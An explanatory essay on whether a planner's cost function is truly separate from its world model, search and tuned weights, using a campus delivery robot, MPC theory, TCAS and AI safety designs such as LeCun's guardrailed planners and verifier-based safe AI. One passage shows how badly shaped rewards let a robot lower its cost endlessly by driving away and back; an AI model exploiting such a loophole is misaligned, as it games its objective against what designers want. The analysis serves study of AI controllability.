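# Whether the Objectives of Deployed Planners Are Really Separate from Their Models, Search Heuristics and Tuned Cost Weights

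## What a planner's objective is, and what it would mean for it to be separate

A planner is a computer program that chooses actions by predicting their results and comparing the predictions. Planners steer robots and cars, run chemical plants and heat buildings. Engineers often describe them as modular, with one part that predicts the world, one part that searches through possible actions, and a cost function that encodes what the designers want. On that description, the objective is an input like any other, so people can learn a planner's objective by reading its cost function and change that objective by writing a new one.

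However, engineers adjust the numbers in the cost function until the whole system behaves well, so a number may reflect a fault in the prediction or the search as much as what anyone wants. We therefore need to check whether a planner's objective is separate, and that requires a few definitions.

### The four parts of a planner

Imagine a robot that carries parcels across a university campus, from the mail room to the library. Its planner has four parts.

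The *model* is the planner's rule for predicting what follows from each action. The robot's model gives the time to drive each stretch of path and assumes that people nearby will keep moving exactly as they are now. The *coded cost* is the function in the program that assigns a number to a predicted trip, with lower numbers being better. (Some fields maximise a reward instead, which is equivalent with the sign reversed.) Here the coded cost is the seconds of travel plus the seconds spent within a metre of a person multiplied by a *cost weight*, a number that sets how much a term counts relative to the others.

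The *search method* generates candidate routes and looks for the one with the lowest coded cost. A campus has too many routes to try them all, so the search relies on *heuristics*, which are estimates or rules that guide it. One simple heuristic estimates the remaining travel time by dividing the straight-line distance to the library by the robot's top speed. The search can then try promising junctions first.

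### Planning under chance, and planning a short way ahead

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P$ that gives the probability of each next state, a stage cost $l(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Its expected summed cost, starting from state $s$, is

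$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, l(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, l(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, l(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \big], \qquad s_0 = s$$

where $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the state and action at step $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. A $\gamma$ below 1 makes later costs count for less. To solve the MDP is to find a policy whose $V^{\pi}$ is as low as possible from every state.

An MDP assumes that the planner has access to the full state, but a robot, for example, cannot see around corners. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the planner receives only observations and must estimate the state from its observations and actions so far.

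In this formula the objective really is separate. $P$ and $l$ are different symbols, and a mathematician can change $l$ and leave $P$ alone. But exact solutions are out of reach for most real problems, and planners approximate. *Model predictive control* (MPC) is a common way to do it. The planner looks only $N$ steps ahead, usually with a simplified model $f$ that ignores chance, carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the new state and plans again. At each step it solves

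$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \big[\, \hat l(x_0,u_0) + \hat l(x_1,u_1) + \cdots + \hat l(x_{N-1},u_{N-1}) + \hat T(x_N) \,\big], \qquad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$$

where $x_k$ and $u_k$ are planned states and actions, and $\hat l$ is the stage cost as written into the planner. The last term is the *terminal cost*, a cost on the final state of the short plan that stands in for everything after it. If the delivery robot plans ten seconds ahead, the library lies beyond every plan it considers, and only a terminal cost can make ten seconds of driving towards the library look better than ten seconds of driving away.

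Reiter and colleagues use one symbol for the cost that defines the problem and another, $\hat l$, for the approximation inside the planner. The two costs are often the same, but they may differ because the solver needs a function it can handle quickly, and because the aim is good behaviour in the real environment, whatever function produces it. Economic MPC uses the quantity of interest itself as the cost, such as energy or money, while tracking MPC penalises departures from a reference path. Engineers also often replace hard limits with weighted penalties, partly so that the solver still returns a plan when no plan satisfies every limit.

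The terminal cost mixes the objective with the model even further. Ideally it equals the whole future cost from the last planned state, which depends on how the world behaves as well as on what people want. One standard method computes it from a linearised version of the model, so changing the model changes the terminal cost. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024) points out that designing a nontrivial terminal cost usually requires the true model, which engineers seldom have. Reiter and colleagues report that, in practice, engineers often choose the terminal cost by rule of thumb or to keep the system stable.

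### Three senses of "objective"

People use "the objective" for at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The *task objective* is what the designers or operators want, the standard by which they judge the finished system. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, place it outside the machine. They define a utility function over whole histories of the world, which sets the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain a copy of it. The *coded cost* is the function that the planner's search minimises. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, describe the same split as one between evaluating behaviour and guiding it. They note that conventional reinforcement learning uses a single reward for both, although a different guiding reward can help a limited agent do better by the designer's standard.

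Often nobody has written the task objective down. Leike, Krueger and colleagues write in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that reward functions are hard to design partly because the user has only an implicit understanding of the task. In industry, according to *Tuning of multivariable model predictive controllers through expert bandit feedback* (2020), the trade-off between competing aims is usually not available in explicit form, and a human expert in effect solves an optimisation problem by adjusting the controller until the results look right. The roboticist Anca Dragan, in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalled that researchers "used to pretend" that they could just write the reward function down.

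The *as-if cost* is a cost function that would make the system's observed behaviour optimal, whether or not it appears anywhere in the code.

All three can differ in the delivery robot. Suppose the university considers one second close to a person as bad as six seconds of delay. The route through the courtyard takes 100 seconds, and the empty service road takes 160. People in the courtyard stop to talk, so the robot spends 12 seconds close to them. By the university's standard the courtyard counts as 100 + 6 × 12 = 172 seconds, so the road is better. But the model assumes that walkers keep walking, and it predicts only 4 seconds close to people. With a weight of 6, the planner computes 100 + 6 × 4 = 124 for the courtyard, and the robot goes that way. This is *model error*, a difference between what the model predicts and what happens. If the engineers raise the weight to 18, the planner computes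 100 + 18 × 4 = 172, and the robot takes the road.

People queuing at a coffee cart elsewhere on campus stand still, so the model predicts their movements correctly. A shortcut past the queue saves 40 seconds but brings the robot close to people for 3 seconds. The university would accept that, since its weight of 6 gives a penalty of 6 × 3 = 18, which is less than 40. The planner uses a weight of 18, which gives a penalty of 18 × 3 = 54, so it takes the longer route. If the model's error in the courtyard is always threefold, the weights are as follows.

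| Cost of one second near a person, in seconds of delay | Courtyard | Coffee queue |
|---|---|---|
| Task objective | 6 | 6 |
| Coded cost | 18 | 18 |
| As-if cost | 6 | 18 |

The bottom row appears nowhere in the program, and nobody at the university would endorse it. The right value for the coded weight here depends on the model it is used with. Such dependence, whether on the model, the search or the heuristics, is called *entanglement*. If the engineers repair the model, they will have to choose the weight again, which is called *retuning*.

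### Behaving as if, and computing with

Saying that a system behaves as if it maximised a utility function is a much weaker claim than saying that it computes with one, and the best-known results in decision theory support only the weaker claim. *Math for AI safety* (2026) restates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. If the preferences rank every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, and satisfy continuity and independence, then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. The theorem concerns only the pattern of the preferences, so it would hold even for somebody who had never calculated anything.

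Theorists disagree about what this utility function is. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, whereas the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists treats them as a record of choices or dispositions to choose.

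For planners, we can settle half of this dispute by reading the program. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. This depends on the system's structure, so its behaviour can't settle the question. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser. Planning algorithms are optimisers, while a trained neural network may or may not be one. Once training ends, the network's outputs no longer depend on the function that scored it, whereas a planner uses its coded cost every time it plans. This makes planners the strongest candidates for having a separate objective.

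As-if objectives, on the other hand, are easy to find. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap has one, which scores 1 for doing whatever a bottle cap does and 0 otherwise. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a general version in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They show that every system can be interpreted in terms of goals and beliefs, though possibly only in a trivial way, and that most systems can be interpreted in many ways. Saying that a system has an as-if objective is informative only if we restrict which costs count. The engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether every control rule that stabilises a linear system is optimal for some meaningful cost, which for such systems means a quadratic penalty on the state plus another on the control effort. He found that some are not, as *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) recounts.

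A further difficulty for separateness is that the cost inferred from a planner's behaviour depends on the dynamics the observer assumes. Inverse optimal control, which infers a cost from behaviour, normally takes the dynamics as known, as *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) does. From the same behaviour, an observer who knows how people in the courtyard really move will infer the bottom row of the table, while one who uses the robot's mistaken model will infer 18 everywhere, which is the coded cost. In the framework of McGregor and colleagues, the goal and the supposed environment form a single object, so changing one changes the other. Here, *as-if cost* means the cost inferred with the real world's dynamics, since that is where the operators have to live with the results.

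The search method raises the same problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats an agent as a reward paired with a "planner", used broadly to mean any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. It calls a pair compatible if it yields the observed behaviour. Very different pairs can be compatible with the same behaviour. For example, a program that chooses routes by minimising a cost function behaves exactly like one that maximises the negative of that function. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) posits that someone who knows both the behaviour and the planner can deduce the reward. Engineers who have the source code are in that position, but they can read the coded cost directly.

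A planner's explicit cost function may still match neither what its designers want nor what its behaviour shows. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) describes a procedure in which engineers first tune a simple linear controller by any method they like, then compute a cost function that makes model predictive control (MPC) reproduce it where possible. This cost is what the planner actually minimises, but it is also an as-if cost, because it was derived from a controller the engineers had already tuned.

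### Two tests and three views

The word "separate" needs a meaning that one can check against a real system. Two tests supply it.

A planner passes the *audit test* if reading its coded cost tells you what the system will pursue. The delivery robot fails because someone who reads "18" will expect it to accept up to eighteen seconds of delay to avoid one second near a person, which is right at the coffee queue but wrong in the courtyard. A reader who also studied the model, or ran the whole program in simulation, could discover this, but they would be auditing the system rather than its objective.

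The *replacement test* is to put in a new cost, change nothing else, and check whether the planner behaves well by the new cost. Suppose that after complaints the university decides that a second near a person is worth thirty seconds of delay, and an engineer enters 30. The robot then behaves as the university wishes at the queue, but in the courtyard it behaves as if the figure were 10. Entering 90 would correct its behaviour in the courtyard but make it far too timid at the queue. Since no real planner is perfect, the fair comparison is with the same planner after retuning. The more retuning improves the results by the new cost, the worse the original planner failed the test.

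A planner that faithfully follows its current cost function can pass the audit test but fail the replacement test, because its heuristics suit only that function. Another planner might work well with any replacement but fail the audit test because its current cost function is a large neural network that nobody can read. The argument is about planners that lack both a correct model and an exact search, since a planner with both would pass the replacement test by definition, and the audit test too if its cost function were legible.

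On one view, the objective is a separate input that designers specify and the rest of the planner serves. Others treat the cost function as a set of tuning parameters, whose proper values are whatever makes the whole system work. The set-up in *Stability-informed Bayesian Optimization for MPC Cost Function Learning* (2024) closely fits the tuning view, because a single list of learnable parameters can enter the stage cost, the terminal cost, the prediction model and the constraints.

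A middle view is that separation isn't automatic, but engineers can build it in and maintain it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes an architecture of this kind for AI systems, in which the world model, the specification of acceptable effects and the verifier are distinct components. Control theorists have a related disagreement about whether engineers can justifiably fit a model to data without regard to the cost function and then plan with it. Critics say that no principle justifies this separation. *The Bayesian Separation Principle for Data-driven Control* (2024) argues that one does, provided that engineers fit the model by Bayesian methods.

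## The view that the objective is a separate input

### A solver takes a model and a cost

The case for separateness starts with the definition of an MDP. An exact solver is a program that takes a transition rule $P$ and a stage cost $l$, and returns an optimal policy:

$$\pi^* = \mathrm{Solve}(P,\, l)$$

If the designers want a different objective, they pass in a new cost $l'$ and get back the best policy for $l'$. The model and the solver's code stay the same.

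The usual method is dynamic programming. It relies on an equation for $V^*(s)$, the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$:

$$V^*(s) = \min_a \Big[\, l(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The bracket adds the immediate cost of an action to the average cost of everything that follows it. For a problem with a fixed end, the solver begins at the last step, where nothing follows, and works backwards until it has a best action for every state. The procedure is the same whatever numbers $l$ contains.

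The separation is even clearer when the coded cost is a weighted sum. The model determines a route's seconds of travel and seconds near people, and the weights only combine those totals. If the delivery robot had a correct model, it would predict 100 seconds of travel and 12 seconds near people for the courtyard, against 160 and 0 for the service road. With a weight of $w$ it would compare $100 + 12w$ with 160, so it would take the road whenever $w$ exceeded 5. The university's figure of 6 would send it along the road. If the university then decided that parcels were arriving too late and lowered the figure to 4, the courtyard would total 148 and the robot would take it. If complaints pushed the figure up to 30, the robot would avoid both the courtyard and the coffee queue. Each time the university would get what it asked for, and nobody would need to watch the robot to find the right weight.

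Some real problems are small enough to solve by computing an action for every state in advance. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a solver that takes two inputs, a probabilistic model of aircraft motion and a "utility model" of safety and operational aims. It produces a table of the advice to give pilots in each situation. The problem may need as many as 10 million states, and there are more possible trajectories than particles in the universe. Dynamic programming accounts for all of them in about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer, because it doesn't list them individually. To update the system, engineers compute a new table and upload it to the aircraft without changing the code.

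### One solver for many problems

Researchers in automated planning have built whole programs around this idea. Since the late 1990s they have written problems in a common language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the actions, with the conditions under which each is possible and the effects it has. A problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. For the delivery robot, the action of driving could look like this:

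```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (path ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?from)) (robot-at ?to)
               (increase (total-cost) (seconds ?from ?to))))
```

The goal is a separate line, `(robot-at library)`, and another line sets `total-cost` as the quantity to minimise. An engineer can send the robot to the gym instead by changing one word, or discourage it from using a certain path by changing one number. The planner that reads these files contains no code about robots or campuses, and the same program can route trucks or solve sliding-tile puzzles. It usually computes even its heuristics automatically from the files. Planning researchers call such a planner "domain-independent", and the organisers of their competitions test for this by running planners on domains that the developers have not seen.

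The claim concerns correctness rather than speed. A planner with a complete and optimal search will find the lowest-cost plan for any goal if it has enough time and memory, but no known method solves every PDDL problem quickly, and many planners return good plans rather than optimal ones. PDDL also lists an action's cost among its effects, as the last line of the example shows, so part of the objective is in the file that describes the world, though an engineer can still change the cost without changing anything else.

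General solvers for MDPs and POMDPs handle random outcomes as well. A POMDP solver needs one more input, a rule for how likely each observation is in each state, and it plans over *beliefs*, which are probability distributions over the states the world might be in. The cost remains a function of states and actions. If a robot can't see around a corner, its designers don't need to add a bonus for slowing down to look. An exact solver's plan will include looking whenever the information reduces the expected cost by more than the delay adds. This is an important part of the case for separateness, because designers can leave useful intermediate behaviour out of the objective and use the solver to derive it. In practice, exact solutions are feasible only for small POMDPs.

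### The maintenance argument

Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, defended separateness on practical grounds in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*. Large aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Over several decades, its engineers simulated encounters, examined the ones that went badly and adjusted the rules by hand. The paper reports that the resulting logic contained many parameters tuned to varying extents, and heuristic rules "whose justification has been lost". When engineers tried to correct a problem in one part of the logic, unexpected effects appeared in other parts.

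Such rules mix what the designers want with what they expect to happen. Many of the rules and settings in TCAS compensate for noisy sensors and for differences in how pilots respond, as Kochenderfer and colleagues explain in the 2012 article. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS had advised climbing. The logic did not allow for a pilot who disobeyed in this way, and engineers later modified it for that specific situation. If the design had included an explicit model of pilots, engineers could have revised the model and recomputed the advice for every situation at once.

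The 2010 report therefore proposed that engineers write down the models and the performance metrics and let a computer derive the logic. The safety community can check a model of pilot response times or sensor error against operational data. The cost function weighs the penalty for alerting a pilot against the penalty for a collision, and people can discuss both directly. When the airspace or the sensors change, engineers update the models and rerun the optimisation.

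A simplified example in the 2012 article assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. The computed logic therefore issues no alert in the last five seconds before a potential collision, when an alert could no longer help. If engineers change the model so that some pilots respond immediately, the solver extends the alerts closer to the collision, even with the costs unchanged. The solver also delays some alerts when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, since a short wait may reveal which of them will end up higher. Nobody had written a rule for this delay, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

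In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledged that an engineer may not be able to understand the computed logic by looking at it, so regulators would need confidence in the method that generated it. In effect, reviewers would audit the model and the costs instead of the rules. The promised savings also depend on the costs remaining right when the model changes. If engineers have to retune the costs after every revision, they lose part of those savings.

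### Changes to a cost that leave the objective alone

Engineers often add terms to a cost function that nobody wants for their own sake, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal. Anyone who holds that the objective is a separate input has to explain this practice. One answer is that some added terms provably don't change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the best-known result of this kind in 1999, and the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace a similar one to Evan Porteus in 1975.

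Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state. This is the *potential*. Then replace the stage cost with

$$l'(s,a,s') = l(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Each step now includes a charge for the potential of the state the agent enters and a refund for the potential of the state it leaves. Along a path from $s_0$ to $s_N$, the added terms sum to

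$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \cdots + [\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potential terms cancel. If the potential is zero wherever a path can end, or if the path never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This amount is the same for all plans from the same starting state, so adding it can't change their order.

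For the delivery robot, let $\Phi$ be the straight-line distance to the library divided by top speed, and suppose it equals 80 seconds at the mail room. With no discounting, the added terms reduce the cost of every route to the library by exactly 80. By the university's standard, the courtyard falls from 172 to 92 and the service road from 160 to 80, so the road is still better by 12. The added terms lower the cost when the robot moves closer to the library and raise it again when the robot retreats. Tripling $\Phi$ would also preserve the ranking, as long as retreating still raised the cost by as much as progress lowered it. If the tripled terms only rewarded progress, the robot could drive straight away from the library for ten seconds and back for ten at top speed, which would add 20 seconds of travel time and subtract 30 for progress. It could lower its cost indefinitely by repeating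 this.

Multiplying the whole cost by a positive number doesn't change the robot's choice of route either. But adding a constant to the cost of every second of travel can change it when trips differ in length. If the cost per second rises from 1 to 2, the courtyard comes to 200 + 72 = 272 and the road to 320, so the robot switches to the courtyard.

These results distinguish changes that are harmless in every world from changes that happen to be harmless in one. Raising the weight from 6 to 7 would not change the robot's choices in the courtyard or at the coffee queue, but it might change a route somewhere else on campus. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a partial converse, that if the transition rule may be anything, potential terms are the only additive terms that always preserve the best policies. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) make the same point, and add that even a terrible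 potential can slow learning but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

Potential terms help the search without altering the objective. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners that estimate the long-run value of each action in each state. One received shaped rewards throughout, while the other received the ordinary rewards but began with estimates set from the potential. Both made the same updates, so the shaping amounted to an initial guess at those values. The best possible guess is $\Phi = V^*$, the optimal value function. With that potential, *Reward Shaping* notes, the lowest achievable cost from every state becomes zero, so a planner could act optimally by looking one step ahead.

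An engineer could therefore write the task into a simple reward and put all the extra guidance in a potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, describes this as an attractive way to divide the work of reward design, but reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used added terms that lack the guarantee. The cancellation can also fail in MPC, because ten-second plans end in different places, so $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ differs between them and acts as a terminal cost.

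### AI safety proposals that rely on separation

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who chairs the company AMI Labs, wants to build general AI systems as planners, partly because he thinks a planner's objective is easier to control. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the design. A learned world model predicts the results of actions, an "actor" searches for the actions with the lowest cost, and the cost has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures immediate discomfort, including damage to the agent and violations of fixed behavioural constraints, and training cannot change it. The *critic* is a trained module that predicts future intrinsic cost. Slides from LeCun (2022) also assign subgoals to the trained part and make it configurable for different tasks.

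Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, compare the design to MPC with a learned model. Unlike in reinforcement learning, they write, the cost function is known, so the system can evaluate an action without trying it. LeCun's claim about safety follows from this. LeCun (2024) listed among the requirements for advanced AI that it be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are*, he proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they can only act towards objectives that people give them, subject to guardrails. These would include submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple guardrails, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to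 design AI with nurturing instincts*).

His position has changed little since. In an April 2026 lecture, *World Models*, LeCun (2026) showed a planner with a task objective and separate guardrail objectives. He advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of MPC, except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. This is a strict form of separateness. If the delivery robot crowds people in the courtyard, its engineers would have to repair the prediction instead of raising the weight to 18. *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting. He granted that building this would not be simple, but considered it a matter of engineering.

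The lecture slides include working examples of a replaceable objective. In the robot planner DINO-WM, the cost is the distance between the predicted final state and a target state, so operators can assign a new task by supplying a new target. However, the planner measures that distance in a representation a neural network learned from images, and the guardrails in LeCun's diagrams also apply to predicted representations. If further training changes what those representations stand for, even a fixed cost formula will measure something different. Designers who install a new intrinsic cost must also retrain the critic, which will otherwise go on predicting the old one.

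*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, led by David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, relies on separation in a different way. Its architecture consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier certifies that the AI system satisfies the specification, either with a proof or with a bound on the probability of a violation. Ideally, society would decide by collective deliberation how much risk the specification permits. That only makes sense if the specification has a meaning that people can debate without knowing how the rest of the system works.

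The main argument for the approach is that tests can't rule out failures in situations that nobody tested. A self-driving car's first million safe miles may be weak evidence that its next million will be safe if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped bring failures below 0.4% per decade.

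This design has an advantage over LeCun's, because a verifier can check a plan without knowing how the planner found it. A poor search may yield a slow or wasteful plan, or none that passes, but a sound verifier will not certify an unsafe one. This guarantee depends on the world model, which the definition requires to cover all future effects relevant to safety and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to write specifications that match what people intended, and suggests using several specifications or a probability distribution over them.

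Recent work has concentrated on the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn both a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse. It cites results in which researchers could measure the abstraction's error. Yu (2026) is more cautious in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, arguing that good predictive accuracy does not establish safety, since errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

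### The conditions the case needs

The solver-as-function argument is valid, so any dispute must be about its premises. One premise is that the model is right. $\mathrm{Solve}(P, l)$ returns the best policy for a world that follows $P$, and if the real world behaves differently, the policy may be poor even as measured by $l$. The model need not be perfect, since a planner only has to rank its options correctly. The delivery robot could misjudge every travel time by a second and still choose the right routes. But it has to rank them correctly for every cost that someone might later install, including costs that depend on details the present cost ignores.

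The search must also be exact, or close to it, for any objective. If a solver came within 1% of the best achievable result for every objective, designers could replace the objective and lose very little. But a solver that comes within 1% for the current objective, after years of adjustment to suit it, might do much worse with a different one. A verifier relaxes this condition for safety constraints, but not for performance.

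The last condition is that someone must have chosen the cost for what it means, not for the behaviour it produces. The university can arrive at 6 by asking how much delay it would accept to spare someone a second of crowding, and that answer remains correct if engineers improve the robot's model. It can arrive at 18 only by watching the robot. The two numbers look alike in the code, and the formalism accepts either. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory had argued for optimising agreed metrics, but even there, according to the 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues, a team repeatedly assessed the computed logic in simulation, recommended changes and tuned it again.

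## Cost weights tuned to make up for a wrong model

### One state, one action and one wrong number

In a smaller problem than the delivery robot's, we can calculate exactly what a tuned weight contains. Let $x$ be a system's distance from its target and $u$ the push that a planner applies. The next state is $x + bu$, and the cost is

$$(x+bu)^2 + r\,u^2$$

The first term penalises the remaining distance, and the second penalises effort. The true value of $b$ is 2, and the designers want $r = 1$. But the planner's model has $b = 1$, so it predicts only half the real effect of every push.

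Setting the derivative to zero gives the best action, $u = -bx/(b^2+r)$. At $x = 1$ this is −0.4, and the real cost is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. With the wrong model and the true weight, the planner chooses −0.5, for a real cost of 0.25. If the engineers raise the coded weight to 1.5, the planner chooses −1/(1 + 1.5) = −0.4, which is the best action. This weight gives the best action from every starting state, because the planner's action and the best action are both proportional to $x$.

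A planner that assumes $b = 1$ and has a coded weight $\rho$ chooses $-x/(1+\rho)$. This equals the best action only if $\rho = b + r/b - 1$, which is $1 + r/2$ for $b = 2$. The right coded weight therefore depends on the true $b$, which the engineers don't know, so they can only find 1.5 by trying different values and watching what happens.

| Model's $b$ | True $r$ | Coded weight | Action from $x=1$ | Real cost | Best possible |
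|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.364 | 0.207 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the engineers have corrected the model but left the weight at 1.5, and the cost rises to about 0.207. In the fourth row, the model is still wrong and the designers have decided that effort matters four times as much. Setting the coded weight to 4 gives a cost of 0.52, while setting it to 3 would give 0.50.

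The correction does not follow a simple rule. The coded weight has to be higher than the true weight $r$ when $r$ is below 2, and lower when $r$ is above 2. An engineer who remembered that a coded weight of 1.5 had worked for a true weight of 1, and multiplied it by four to get 6, would end up with a cost of 0.59. The two weights are equal at $r = 2$, so someone who checked the planner only there would wrongly conclude that its coded cost always matches the true one.

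The losses in the third and fourth rows are only 3 or 4 per cent, because cost changes slowly near its minimum. Someone who believes that objectives are separate from models could reasonably accept losses this small. But losses can be much larger when a planner acts repeatedly on the same wrong model.

### A theorem about wrong models

Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a correction of this kind exists for a very wide range of problems. (NMPC is MPC with a nonlinear model.) Let $L$ be the true stage cost, and let $V^*$ be the lowest expected cost achievable in the real world from each state. Suppose the planner uses $V^*$ as its terminal cost, and this as its stage cost:

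$$\hat L(s,a) = L(s,a) + \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[V^*(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[V^*(s')]\big)$$

The bracket measures how much worse the future after this action really is than the model predicts. With these two costs, the planner follows the policy that is best in the real world, however many steps it looks ahead.

The proof uses $Q^*(s,a)$, the real expected cost of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. Since $Q^*(s,a) = L(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[V^*(s')]$, the corrected stage cost is $Q^*(s,a)$ minus the model's average of $\gamma V^*(s')$. Add these up along a predicted path. Each step subtracts the $V^*$ of the state that comes next, and the terminal cost cancels the last subtraction. Regrouping the other terms gives, on average over the model's predictions,

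$$Q^*(s_0,a_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \gamma^k \big[\,Q^*(s_k,a_k) - V^*(s_k)\,\big]$$

Each bracket is the amount by which action $a_k$ falls short of the best action in state $s_k$. It can't be negative, and it is zero when the action is optimal. The best action also minimises the first term. So the truly optimal policy minimises every term at once, whichever states the model predicts.

The theorem requires $V^*$ to stay finite, on average, along the paths that the model predicts under the optimal policy. This condition can fail when there are hard limits, because breaking one has infinite cost. If the model wrongly predicts that the optimal policy will break a limit, the sums are no longer well defined. The planner's cost must also be flexible enough to represent $\hat L$. An infinite-horizon planner can omit the terminal cost only if the discounted $V^*$ shrinks to zero along the predicted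 paths.

The proof also shows that the planner needs almost nothing from its model. Every bracket is smallest at the best action for its own state, so the planner could act well by minimising the corrected cost, without predicting anything. Calculating that cost requires the true transition rule and $V^*$, and anyone who had those could solve the original problem directly. Gros and Zanon accept this, and add that in most non-trivial cases no setting of a planner's parameters reproduces $\hat L$ exactly. They propose adjusting a limited set of parameters by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy from the costs it incurs. Process engineers had a similar "modifier" approach, which adapts the cost function of a plant optimiser and leaves its model unchanged.

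In the scalar example, effort is the stage cost and the squared final distance serves as $V^*$. The correction is $(x+2u)^2 - (x+u)^2 = 2xu + 3u^2$, so the corrected stage cost is $4u^2 + 2xu$. At $x = 1$ and $u = -0.4$ this equals −0.16, so the stage cost rewards this push. The corrected cost has a very different form from $1.5u^2$, but both lead to the same action. The planner correctly predicts a total cost of 0.20 with the corrected cost, but predicts 0.60 with the weight of 1.5.

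The designers' wishes and the facts about the world can still be separated here. An engineer could store $ru^2$ and $2xu + 3u^2$ as two terms and later change $r$ to 4, and the planner would correctly choose −0.25 without retuning. This stops working in longer problems, because $V^*$ depends on $L$.

Gros and Zanon give a case with a long horizon. The real system follows $s' = s + a$, with stage cost $s^2 + 2a^2$ and no discounting. The best rule is $a = -0.5s$, and $V^* = 2s^2$ if we leave out random noise. The model wrongly has $s' = 2s + a$. The corrected stage cost is then

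$$-5s^2 - 4sa + 2a^2$$

Someone reading the first term would think the designers wanted the system to stay away from its target. If the designers decide that effort should count 6 instead of 2, $V^*$ becomes $3s^2$ and the coded weight on $s^2$ has to change from −5 to −8, even though they care about distance as much as before.

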